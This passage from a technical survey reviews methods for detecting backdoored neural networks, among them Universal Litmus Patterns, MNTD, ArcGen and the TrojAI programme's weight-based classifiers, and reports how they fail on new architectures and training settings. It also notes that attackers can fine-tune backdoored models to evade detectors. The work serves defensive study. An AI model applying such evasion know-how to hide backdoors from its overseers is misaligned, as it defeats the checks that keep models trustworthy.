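These results hold for triggers not used in training. Kolouri and colleagues made 20 triggers by hand and used ten for the reference models and the other ten for the test models. On GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, no test attack used the same pair of original and target classes as a reference attack. On MNIST, they reduced the ratio of triggered to clean training images from 50% to 1%, and five patterns still scored above 95%.

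However, within each dataset all 20 triggers were small patches of the same size. On GTSRB, AUC was 0.83 when the reference models used 7 × 7 patches and the test models used 5 × 5 patches, and 0.80 when the sizes were swapped. With patches of matching size, five patterns had scored 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the network, so a two-pixel difference in width lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.16. MNTD, whose reference attacks varied in size and transparency, performed almost as well on much larger new shapes. Separating training triggers from test triggers is good practice, but it is a weak test if both sets contain only similar kinds of triggers.

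### Collections with several architectures

A detector that uses only a model's outputs should, in principle, cope well with new architectures. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) points out that many different sets of weights can represent the same function, which complicates any method that reads weights, and that describing a model by its outputs avoids this problem. But two architectures trained on the same photographs do not learn exactly the same function. They may agree on nearly every road sign and still respond differently to a strange optimised image.

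Kolouri and colleagues tested their GTSRB patterns on networks with randomly varied depth and width. The patterns still worked, and they also transferred between VGG-like and ResNet-like networks in both directions, with some loss of sensitivity. The researchers recommended training on the same type of architecture as the target.

*Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) tested Universal Litmus Patterns independently and found that it did much worse on other networks. The detector's accuracy was 96.5% on its own Tiny-ImageNet networks, but 68.6% on a new collection of CIFAR-10 networks with four architectures (DenseNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and ResNet18), even though it had trained on 80% of that collection. On the first three rounds of TrojAI models, its accuracy was 62.5%, 56.9% and 54.0%, where guessing would give about 50%.

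Edraki and colleagues blame the method's difficulty in finding patterns that work across architectures. This is plausible, but the attacks also differed. Kolouri and colleagues' backdoors each turned one class into one other class, while many in the new collection sent every class to the same label or each class to a different one. MNTD also did poorly on these networks when it used only their outputs, with 64.2% accuracy, but reached 92.5% when the researchers gave it access to the networks' internals. Edraki and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, which scored 98.7%.

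### How ArcGen hides the architecture

In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) plotted the descriptions that MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns produce for GTSRB networks, and found that different architectures occupy different regions. A meta-classifier can learn the boundary between clean and backdoored networks in the regions its training data covers, but that boundary is little help in other regions. ArcGen therefore tries to remove signs of the architecture from the description while keeping signs of the backdoor.

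Like the older detectors, ArcGen first represents a network as a list of its class probabilities on tuned queries. Two alignment layers then transform this list into a new one of the same length, called the features. A small detector network computes a suspicion score from the features.

During training, a second small network, the architecture discriminator, reads the same features and tries to name the architecture they came from. Let $L_{\text{det}}$ be the detector's loss and $L_{\text{arch}}$ the discriminator's. The two sides train against each other:

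$$\min_{X,\,\theta_{\text{align}},\,\theta_{\text{det}}}\ L_{\text{det}}-\lambda L_{\text{arch}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta_{\text{arch}}}\ L_{\text{arch}}$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights $\theta_{\text{arch}}$ to reduce its loss, and adjusts the queries $X$ and the alignment layers to increase that loss while keeping the detector accurate. With three reference architectures, a discriminator that assigns the correct one a probability of 0.9 has a loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If the features contain no information about the architecture, the discriminator does best by assigning each a probability of one third, which gives a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

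A further loss pulls together networks that carry the same backdoor. The defender plants each attack, with the same trigger and target label, in all the reference architectures. For each group $T$ of $n$ such networks, with features $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_n$, the loss is the average cosine distance between two members:

$$L_{\text{same}}(T)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{e}_k\cdot\mathbf{e}_l}{\|\mathbf{e}_k\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_l\|}\right)$$

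The distance is 0 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. ArcGen applies this loss every five passes through the reference models.

ArcGen also sets a random share of each reference model's weights to zero during training. A network with some of its weights missing behaves a little like one with a different architecture, so this gives the detector more varied training examples than the three architectures alone would. Kolouri and colleagues had already applied random dropout to their reference models for the same reason.

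Yang and colleagues removed each part in turn. The table gives AUCs for patch triggers on GTSRB across three architectures that none of the reference models used.

| Version of ArcGen | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Without the same-backdoor loss | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Without the discriminator's loss | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Without either loss | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
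| Without weight masking | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Alignment layers moved into the detector | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Either loss alone provides most of the benefit, but with neither, ArcGen is close to chance on two of the three architectures. The version in the last row has the same layers as the complete one but applies the two losses to the raw outputs instead of the aligned features. It is near chance even on the reference architectures (0.51 to 0.53). Apparently the queries alone cannot hide a model's architecture, and training them to do so makes the detector fail.

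### Accuracy on unseen architectures

In the main test, the reference models used three architectures: a simple convolutional network (CNN), SENet18 and ResNet18. For each architecture, the defender trained 256 clean models and 256 models backdoored with MNTD's random triggers. Yang and colleagues tested all three detectors on the same task. These are the AUCs for patch triggers on GTSRB.

| Architecture | In the reference set? | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
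|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

MNTD is barely better than chance on the three new architectures. Universal Litmus Patterns does no better there, and on EfficientNetB0 it ranks the clean network as more suspicious than the backdoored one in about 68% of pairs. It also does poorly on SENet18 and ResNet18, which were in its reference set. Kolouri and colleagues reached 0.96 on ResNet-like GTSRB networks when all the reference models had that architecture, so this result supports Edraki and colleagues' explanation.

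ArcGen does much better, but its AUC of 0.62 on EfficientNetB0 is still poor. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case, because ArcGen reached 0.75 to 0.89 on the same architecture with MNIST and CIFAR-10. The next table shows the average AUCs for the three reference architectures and for the three new ones.

| Dataset and trigger | MNTD, known → new | Universal Litmus Patterns, known → new | ArcGen, known → new |
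|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, patch | 0.91 → 0.53 | 0.74 → 0.49 | 0.98 → 0.80 |
| GTSRB, blended | 0.91 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.47 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| MNIST, patch | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.95 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.65 | 0.95 → 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.93 → 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.74 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.96 → 0.89 |

ArcGen loses 6 to 19 points on new architectures, but its average scores stay above chance. In the GTSRB patch test, MM-BD, which uses no reference models, scored 0.79 on MobileNetV2 and 0.74 on ShuffleNetV2, well above MNTD, which was trained on reference models of other architectures.

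Yang and colleagues also report a single AUC for all architectures together. For ArcGen on CIFAR-10 patches it is 0.80, while the six separate AUCs average 0.88. They probably computed the single AUC by pooling all the models. If so, clean networks of one architecture often outscored backdoored networks of another, and a defender who does not know the architecture, and so must use one threshold for all of them, would do worse than the separate AUCs suggest.

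New kinds of attack lowered detection scores less than new architectures did. Yang and colleagues tested triggers that add wavy stripes on MNIST, and triggers that warp the image or reduce its colours on GTSRB. None of these appeared in the reference models. On the known architectures, SENet18 and ResNet18, MNTD scored 0.93 to 1.00 and ArcGen 0.95 to 1.00. On the three new architectures, MNTD scored 0.59 to 0.88 and ArcGen 0.72 to 0.94. The high scores on known architectures may be misleading, because the warping and colour attacks also change how the attacker trains the network. MNTD is sensitive to differences in training, so it may have detected those instead of the backdoor.

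### Why MNTD did better in its own test

MNTD's AUCs of 0.52 to 0.57 on new architectures in the GTSRB patch test are far below the 0.81 to 0.90 that Xu and colleagues reported. Their test was small, so each of their six AUCs has a standard error of roughly 0.07. That error is too small to explain the gap, since all six were above 0.8.

The number of reference architectures explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues' reference models covered five architectures, while Yang and colleagues' covered three. In a smaller GTSRB test, MNTD scored 0.55 on ResNet18 when the simple CNN was the only reference architecture, and 0.74 when SENet18 was added.

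The choice of architectures seems to matter even more. Yang and colleagues tried eight reference sets on GTSRB patches, none of which included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0.

| Reference architectures | MNTD: ShuffleNetV2 | MNTD: EfficientNetB0 | ArcGen: ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen: EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
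| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Simple CNN, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Both detectors do worst on the two sets without MobileNetV2, probably because MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are all lightweight designs with similar layers, so one is a good substitute for the others. The main test was unusually hard because it used the second row, in which all the lightweight designs were new to the detector. The 0.52 for ShuffleNetV2 would have been 0.74 to 0.82 with any of the other three-architecture sets.

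Xu and colleagues' held-out networks often had a closely related architecture in the reference set, such as ResNet-50 for ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 for DenseNet-169. This similarity can't fully explain the held-out scores, though, because MobileNet v2 and GoogLeNet had no such counterpart and still scored 0.88 and 0.86.

The task also differed. Xu and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of dogs and cats, so ten queries describe each model with 20 numbers. On GTSRB, the same number of queries gives 430, which leaves more room for architectures to differ. In Yang and colleagues' own test on ten ImageNet classes, MNTD scored 0.73 to 0.79 for patch triggers on five new architectures. These scores are much closer to the original result, even though three of the five architectures were vision transformers, which are very unlike the convolutional networks in the reference set.

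The number of shadow models does not help explain the gap. Xu and colleagues used 64 per architecture, which makes 320, although their paper gives the total as 640. Yang and colleagues used 512 per architecture, or 1,536 in all, and the larger number should have helped MNTD.

New architectures don't explain all of the difference. On CIFAR-10 patches, MNTD scored 0.92 in the original paper but only 0.68 to 0.71 in Yang and colleagues' test on architectures in its reference set. The original test used a single architecture and undertrained target models, whereas Yang and colleagues' clean networks with the three reference architectures were 86% to 92% accurate.

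### New classes

Yang and colleagues also tested a defender who does not know which classes the target model recognises. They trained the detectors on networks for ten ImageNet classes and tested them on networks for ten different ones. The reference architectures were MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and EfficientNetB0. Each cell below gives the AUC with matched classes, then with different classes.

| Target architecture | MNTD, patch | ArcGen, patch | MNTD, blended | ArcGen, blended |
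|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (known) | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| ResNet18 (known) | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| EfficientNetB0 (known) | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.77 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| SENet18 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
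| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.79 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.71 |
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.64 | 0.95 → 0.68 |

On known architectures, the new classes had very little effect on ArcGen, whose AUC fell noticeably only for patches on EfficientNetB0. MNTD's results on known architectures were more uneven, but on average they did not fall much either. This is a little surprising, because the first output of a reference model and the first output of a target model now represent unrelated classes. The meta-classifier may not depend on what the classes are, since each backdoored reference model has a randomly chosen target label. If so, Xu and colleagues may not have needed to match rockets to aeroplanes when they substituted TinyImageNet for CIFAR-10.

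The losses are much larger where the architecture is also new. For patch triggers, ArcGen lost 6 to 11 points on every new architecture. For blended triggers, it lost nothing on the two new convolutional networks but 12, 24 and 27 points on the transformers. Testing each mismatch separately would therefore underestimate the damage from both at once. The transformers also started from pretrained weights, so they differed from the reference models in training as well as design.

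Yang and colleagues conclude that ArcGen remains effective without precise knowledge of the training distribution. This overstates the results for the transformers. ArcGen beats MNTD in every cell of the table, but on ViT-L/32 with blended triggers it scores only 0.68 to MNTD's 0.64. The small differences in the table may be chance, because there were only 64 backdoored models for each attack and architecture. MNTD's score for ViT-L/32 with different classes is identical to four decimal places for both triggers, which could be a copying error.

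The two sets of classes come from the same collection of photographs, and each set has ten. The test therefore does not show how well detection works when, for example, a defender has only holiday photos and the target model classifies X-rays.

### Data, computing time and the number of classes

ArcGen's defender has far more clean data than MNTD's. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker 55% of each training set and the defender the other 45%. On CIFAR-10, the defender's share is 22,500 images, compared with 1,000 in Xu and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues explain that networks trained on little data may behave unpredictably, making their features hard to analyse. They add that the attacker needed enough data to produce target models as good as those in real use.

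This choice is reasonable given how MNTD failed on well-trained targets, but it makes the detector less useful. On CIFAR-10, the defender's clean networks averaged 89.4% accuracy and the attacker's clean networks 89.6%. On GTSRB, the defender's were slightly more accurate, so in both cases the defender could do without the suspect model. On ImageNet, the targets reached 84% accuracy and the reference models 73%, so the defender would have a reason to want the suspect model. Yang and colleagues did not report how ArcGen performs with a smaller share of the data.

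The generous split also means that ArcGen's tests provide little evidence about mismatched training. Qiu and colleagues had shown that training the clean target models for longer could reduce MNTD's performance to chance. On the three smaller datasets, ArcGen's reference and target models reached almost the same accuracy, and none of the tests varied the length of training. The discriminator learns to hide differences between architectures, but the method has no equivalent for differences in training.

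The 1,536 reference models for one dataset took about 15 minutes each to train, or 48 hours in total on eight graphics cards. Training the detector on GTSRB took another 3.5 hours, compared with about half an hour for MNTD. Yang and colleagues argue that ArcGen needs less computation in the long run because a defender can reuse the same models for targets of any architecture, while the older methods need new ones each time. This advantage depends on having a good reference set. Adding the simple CNN to SENet18, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 reduced ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.90 to 0.73, and MNTD's fell too. They acknowledge that more architectures do not always help and leave the reason to future work. A defender who cannot identify the target's architecture has no obvious way to tell which reference set will suit it.

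Attackers who know the detector can also weaken it. Kolouri and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the patterns and the classifier could train backdoored networks that passed the test. ArcGen resists such attacks better, but not fully. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks to lower their suspicion scores, its AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.84, depending on the architecture.

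None of the three detectors can check a model that has more or fewer classes than the reference models. Yang and colleagues say that the defender must then retrain the detector. The defender would also need to train new reference models, because the old ones have the wrong number of outputs.

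## The TrojAI programme: classifiers trained on model weights

A defender who uses MNTD, Universal Litmus Patterns or ArcGen needs hundreds or thousands of reference models before checking anything. In TrojAI, the organisers trained the reference models and tested research teams' detectors on other models from the same collections. The teams could also read the models' weights, and several teams trained classifiers directly on the weights.

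### How a round worked

IARPA wanted software that could detect backdoors quickly and reliably before anyone deployed a model. The programme began in 2020 with image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, reinforcement-learning agents, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion weights.

For most rounds, the organisers divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. Teams received the training set with its labels. Their results on the test set determined their place on a public leaderboard, and the holdout set provided a further check that they could not influence through repeated submissions. Teams submitted each detector as a self-contained program, which the American standards agency NIST ran on its own machines without a network connection, so teams could not examine the hidden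 models by hand. The detector had to return the probability that each hidden model was backdoored.

The training sets shrank as the models grew, from about a thousand labelled models in the early image rounds to 121 in an object-detection round in February 2023 and 12 in a language-model round in April 2024.

This was a favourable setting for a trained detector. The hidden models came from the same production process as the labelled ones, so a team could learn what that process's backdoors looked like without guessing the attack or collecting matched data. The organisers also kept the clean and backdoored models clearly distinct. They selected models that did their ordinary task accurately and whose triggers worked reliably. They also tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model and can look much like triggers. They left out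 over 28,000 other models that missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. A defender vetting a downloaded model doesn't have the benefit of this filtering, and usually has no labelled models from the same production process.

### From weights to features

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights so that some neurons respond to the trigger. Weight analysis looks for traces of this change without running the network. The version from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the teams whose work Reese and colleagues describe, has three steps.

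The first is to summarise each layer. Its weights form a matrix, or a larger array that the detector flattens into one. The detector computes simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, and measures of how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are. It also computes norms, which measure the overall size of the matrix, and singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. With singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, one useful summary is the stable rank:

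$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose a layer has singular values 4, 3, 3 and 2. Its stable rank is 38/16, or about 2.4. If a backdoor strengthened one direction so that the first value rose to 8, the stable rank would fall to 86/64, or about 1.3. Real backdoors may not change the stable rank this clearly, so the detector computes many statistics and uses a classifier to select among them.

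Next, the detector joins the statistics from all the layers into one list. It can summarise each layer as a whole or each channel within it separately. Summarising by channel makes the list longer but may catch a change that affects only one channel.

The last step is to train a classifier on the lists and their labels. ICSI used methods such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both combine many decision trees, each of which classifies a model through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest weight in the fifth layer exceeds a certain value. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on different random samples of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

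Some backdoors can be found without a trained classifier. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) examines the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every input to one class, a much wider range of internal features must lead to that class than to the others, and the average weight in its row tends to rise. An outlier test can then compare the rows. For example, if five rows have sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0, the gap between the highest and its neighbour is 2.5 out of a total range of 3.0, a ratio of 0.83. Labelled reference models still help the defender set the threshold, because the normal variation between rows differs by architecture and dataset.

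### Why the order of neurons should not matter

Neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If someone swaps two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly the same function. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(\mathbf{x})=W_2\,s(W_1\mathbf{x})$, where $s$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

$$W_2P^{\top}s(PW_1\mathbf{x})=W_2P^{\top}P\,s(W_1\mathbf{x})=W_2\,s(W_1\mathbf{x}).$$

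A layer of only 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. A classifier that relied on the weight in a particular position could fail on a reordered copy of a model it was trained on, and an attacker could reorder the neurons to cause this failure. The same problem arises without an attacker when networks are trained from different random starts, because a neuron with a certain function in one network may be anywhere in the layer in another.

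ICSI's layer statistics avoid this because they don't depend on the order of the neurons. Suppose one neuron has incoming weights 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.2 and −0.5. Swapping the neurons changes the first number in the weight matrix from 0.9 to 0.2, but the maximum stays at 0.9, the mean stays at 0.175, and the singular values don't change.

A team from SRI International tried to learn features with this property instead of choosing them by hand. It started from a general formula and kept only the terms that reordering cannot change. Let $S$ be the sum of the inputs and $Q$ the sum of their squares, neither of which depends on the order. Up to squared terms, the formula becomes

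$$k_0+k_1S+k_2Q+k_3S^2.$$

This formula has four parameters regardless of the number of inputs, whereas an unrestricted formula of the same kind has 13 for three inputs and over 10,000 for a hundred. SRI built neural networks on this principle and applied them to whole weight matrices.

On the first malware round, where the models checked PDF files, a network that took the raw weights as input reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues. ICSI's ready-made statistics reached 0.99. SRI's networks ignored the order of the layers so that they might work on new architectures, but the team suspected that this discarded too much information. SRI tested the raw-weight version only on the small PDF models because ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would not fit in the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

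### A linear classifier on the raw weights

Another approach keeps the individual weights and fits the simplest possible classifier to them. It lists all of a model's weights as $\mathbf{t}$ and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of a backdoor:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{t}+b)}}$$

Training chooses the coefficients $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Because a model may have millions of weights, the method first tests each weight array separately and keeps the 25 arrays that best distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. It then keeps the 1,000 most informative weights in those arrays. It also rescales the weights and subtracts those of a reference model. If both models come from the same pretrained model, the subtraction leaves mainly the changes from fine-tuning. Without the subtraction, AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on round 10 and from 0.97 to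 0.90 on round 15.

The classifier uses each number's position in its array, so it should work best when a position means the same thing in every model. The researchers also made a version that ignores order by sorting the numbers within each array. The table compares the sorted and unsorted versions on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and on round 11 of TrojAI, which used pretrained networks.

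| Networks | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

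Sorting made the detector work on three of the four randomly initialised groups but worsened it on all the pretrained ones, where it discarded useful information about position. Each competition result comes from repeated tests on 10% of 250 networks, so small differences mean little, but the pattern is clear. A defender therefore needs to know whether the target and reference models started from the same pretrained model. Detectors for LoRA adapters have a similar advantage because an adapter contains only the changes to a known base model.

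In a separate test on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the sorted version had an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 reference models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 even when the reference and test models had different triggers, one a checkerboard and the other a watermark. This suggests that weight features can carry over between attacks, although two fixed patterns on very small networks are an easy case.

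### Results by round

The next table shows how ICSI's pipeline performed on rounds 12 to 18 and how many labelled models each training set contained. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
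| 12 | Malware detection I | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 48, later 384 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Five of the seven AUCs are excellent, and the detector achieved them with about 100 to 200 reference models, far fewer than MNTD's 4,096. The whole evaluation took only 9 to 50 minutes on six of the rounds. Round 13 took 34 hours because the team extracted far more features and computed eigenvalues for many weight arrays.

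AUC alone would also be misleading for round 18. The AUC of 0.72 is well above chance, but the cross-entropy of 0.97 is worse than predicting 0.5 for every model, so the detector must have given some of them high-confidence wrong predictions. The organisers issued this collection twice, first with 48 labelled models and then with 384. Reese and colleagues do not say which version ICSI used, so it is unclear whether a shortage of reference models explains the poor result.

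### Larger models need more reference models

ICSI also varied the size of the models while keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed, and detection accuracy fell as size increased. One possible reason is that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many changes, each too small to stand out, while a small network needs larger ones. The task also matters, because a network has more spare capacity for a backdoor when its ordinary work is simple for its size. However, the comparison mixed architectures, and ICSI thought that backdoors might be easier to see in some than in others.

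The other likely reason is that bigger models yield more features, and with few reference models some will separate the two classes by luck. Suppose there are 12 reference models, 6 of them backdoored, and a weight has nothing to do with the backdoor. There are 924 ways to choose which six models have the highest values of that weight. Two of these separate the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, so the probability of this happening by chance is 2/924, or 1 in 462. A model with 7 billion weights would have about 15 million that separate the classes by chance.

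A classifier cannot distinguish these lucky weights from informative ones, so it fails on new models. Summarising each layer helps but does not remove the problem. The April 2024 round had 12 labelled models, some with 7 billion weights. With 20 statistics for each of 300 weight matrices, there are 6,000 features, and about 13 of them would separate the 12 models perfectly by chance. Training enough reference models to fix this would be very expensive, because each one is a large language model.

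### Transfer between rounds and settings

The programme's two object-detection rounds show the effect of more varied reference models. Round 10 had 144 labelled models, covering two architectures and one dataset. Round 13 had a similar number, 121, but they covered three architectures and several datasets.

| Method | Round 10 AUC | Round 13 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on weights, best version | 0.96 | 0.56 |
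| Trigger inversion | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The linear classifier's performance fell almost to chance, even though its training models still came from the same process as the hidden ones. Trigger inversion, which searches each model for a working trigger, performed almost as well as before. The Purdue University team that built the inversion method argues that round 10's uniformity favoured classifiers trained on whole models. The triggers also differed between the rounds, so the datasets and architectures may not explain the entire drop. Still, about 120 models seem too few to cover that much variety, at least for a linear classifier.

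NIST's evaluators tested transfer between image-classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 by running detectors from each round on models from the other two. A round 3 detector from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on its own round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. SRI's round 4 detectors did not transfer well to the earlier rounds either. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. The evaluators could not run detectors on a different kind of task, because each detector depended on the format of its own round's models.

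They also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of round 4. Three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones, which is a clear sign of overfitting. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams apparently had not used the leaderboard to learn about the test models. Some of the strongest detectors in these rounds were based on trigger inversion, so overfitting was not limited to weight features.

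Combining detectors added another classifier that could overfit. The evaluators trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the outputs of several teams' detectors. In round 8, on question answering, its cross-entropy was 0.33 on the test set but 0.70 on the holdout set, slightly worse than always giving a probability of 0.5. The best single detector scored 0.40 on the same holdout set. Random forests combined detectors more successfully. In round 3, a forest that used three teams' detectors scored 0.15 on the holdout set, compared with 0.23 for the best forest restricted to one team.

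Across the programme, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were robust to changes of architecture and source dataset but extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training epochs, model accuracy and the properties of the trigger. TrojAI's teams usually had labelled examples of the architectures on which they were tested, so the first finding is evidence of robustness within a known set. It need not contradict ArcGen's tests, where detectors performed much worse on new architectures. The sensitivity to training settings agrees with what Qiu and colleagues found for MNTD. The analysis covered only a tiny fraction of the possible settings, with about 300 models for some 900 million combinations in one image round.

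Detectors could also transfer well within one domain. SRI trained a classifier on how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affect its choice of action. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on a game where an agent must avoid lava, and 0.98 on a version with randomised layouts, without retuning. It needed labelled agents for training and clean game states for each check. The general recipe for weight statistics applies to both image classifiers and malware detectors, but moving between domains took far more work because each new domain required new labelled models and usually different features.

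Backdoor strength can also vary, since some attackers may be content with a trigger that works only occasionally. The evaluators tested question-answering detectors on models whose backdoors had been too weak for the original round, and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. In the April 2024 language-model round, the four best detectors all had a perfect AUC on the original test set, but the worst of them fell to about chance on weaker backdoors. That test had only 12 backdoored models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

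### Natural trojans

A classifier learns from labels that record whether somebody planted a backdoor, but a clean model can develop a similar flaw without anyone planting it. If most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans when an attacker could exploit them. In their example, a model sorts aerial photographs into schools, military bases and other sites. Schools often have a football pitch, so an army could build one on a base to make the model classify the base as a school.

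A model with a strong shortcut can be labelled clean even though it has an input pattern that reliably changes its answer. This can cause false alarms and harm training. If some of the clean reference models have strong shortcuts, the classifier has to classify similar behaviour as clean in one model and malicious in another. It can do so only by using some other difference between the models, which may be specific to how the organisers planted their backdoors.

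To see how common this might be, evaluators at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector in the first 12 rounds and listed the clean test models that at least half of the teams misclassified. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, about 7%, and as many as 14% in some rounds. In round 5, half of the misclassified models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. In rounds 4 and 5, these models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a model learns to give the right answer on deliberately altered inputs.

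This last finding makes it doubtful that natural trojans were the cause, because the Purdue team found that natural triggers were especially common in models *without* adversarial training. The misjudged models may instead have been unusual in ways that confused the detectors. The evaluators did not establish that these models contained any exploitable shortcut.

In a more direct test on round 11, the researchers optimised patches of several sizes to make clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers give wrong answers. Large patches often succeeded on both because they covered so much of the sign. Small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, most closely matched the planted triggers. After the researchers excluded patches that had reproduced a planted trigger, the results were similar for clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time,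 whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The researchers concluded that the clean label was still meaningful in this round. That is fair for strong triggers, but the gap would be narrower for an attacker who accepts a lower success rate. The conclusion also depended on the organisers' efforts to build accurate and robust clean models. For a defender with ordinary models, a shortcut that works 60% of the time could be a security problem even if nobody planted it.

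### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Trigger inversion was the other main approach in TrojAI. For an image classifier, the detector takes some clean images and a possible target class, then repeatedly adjusts a patch on the images to make the model assign them to that class. If a small patch works on most of the images, the model may have a backdoor. This method tests the model's behaviour directly, so it depends less on whether the weights resemble those of earlier backdoored models.

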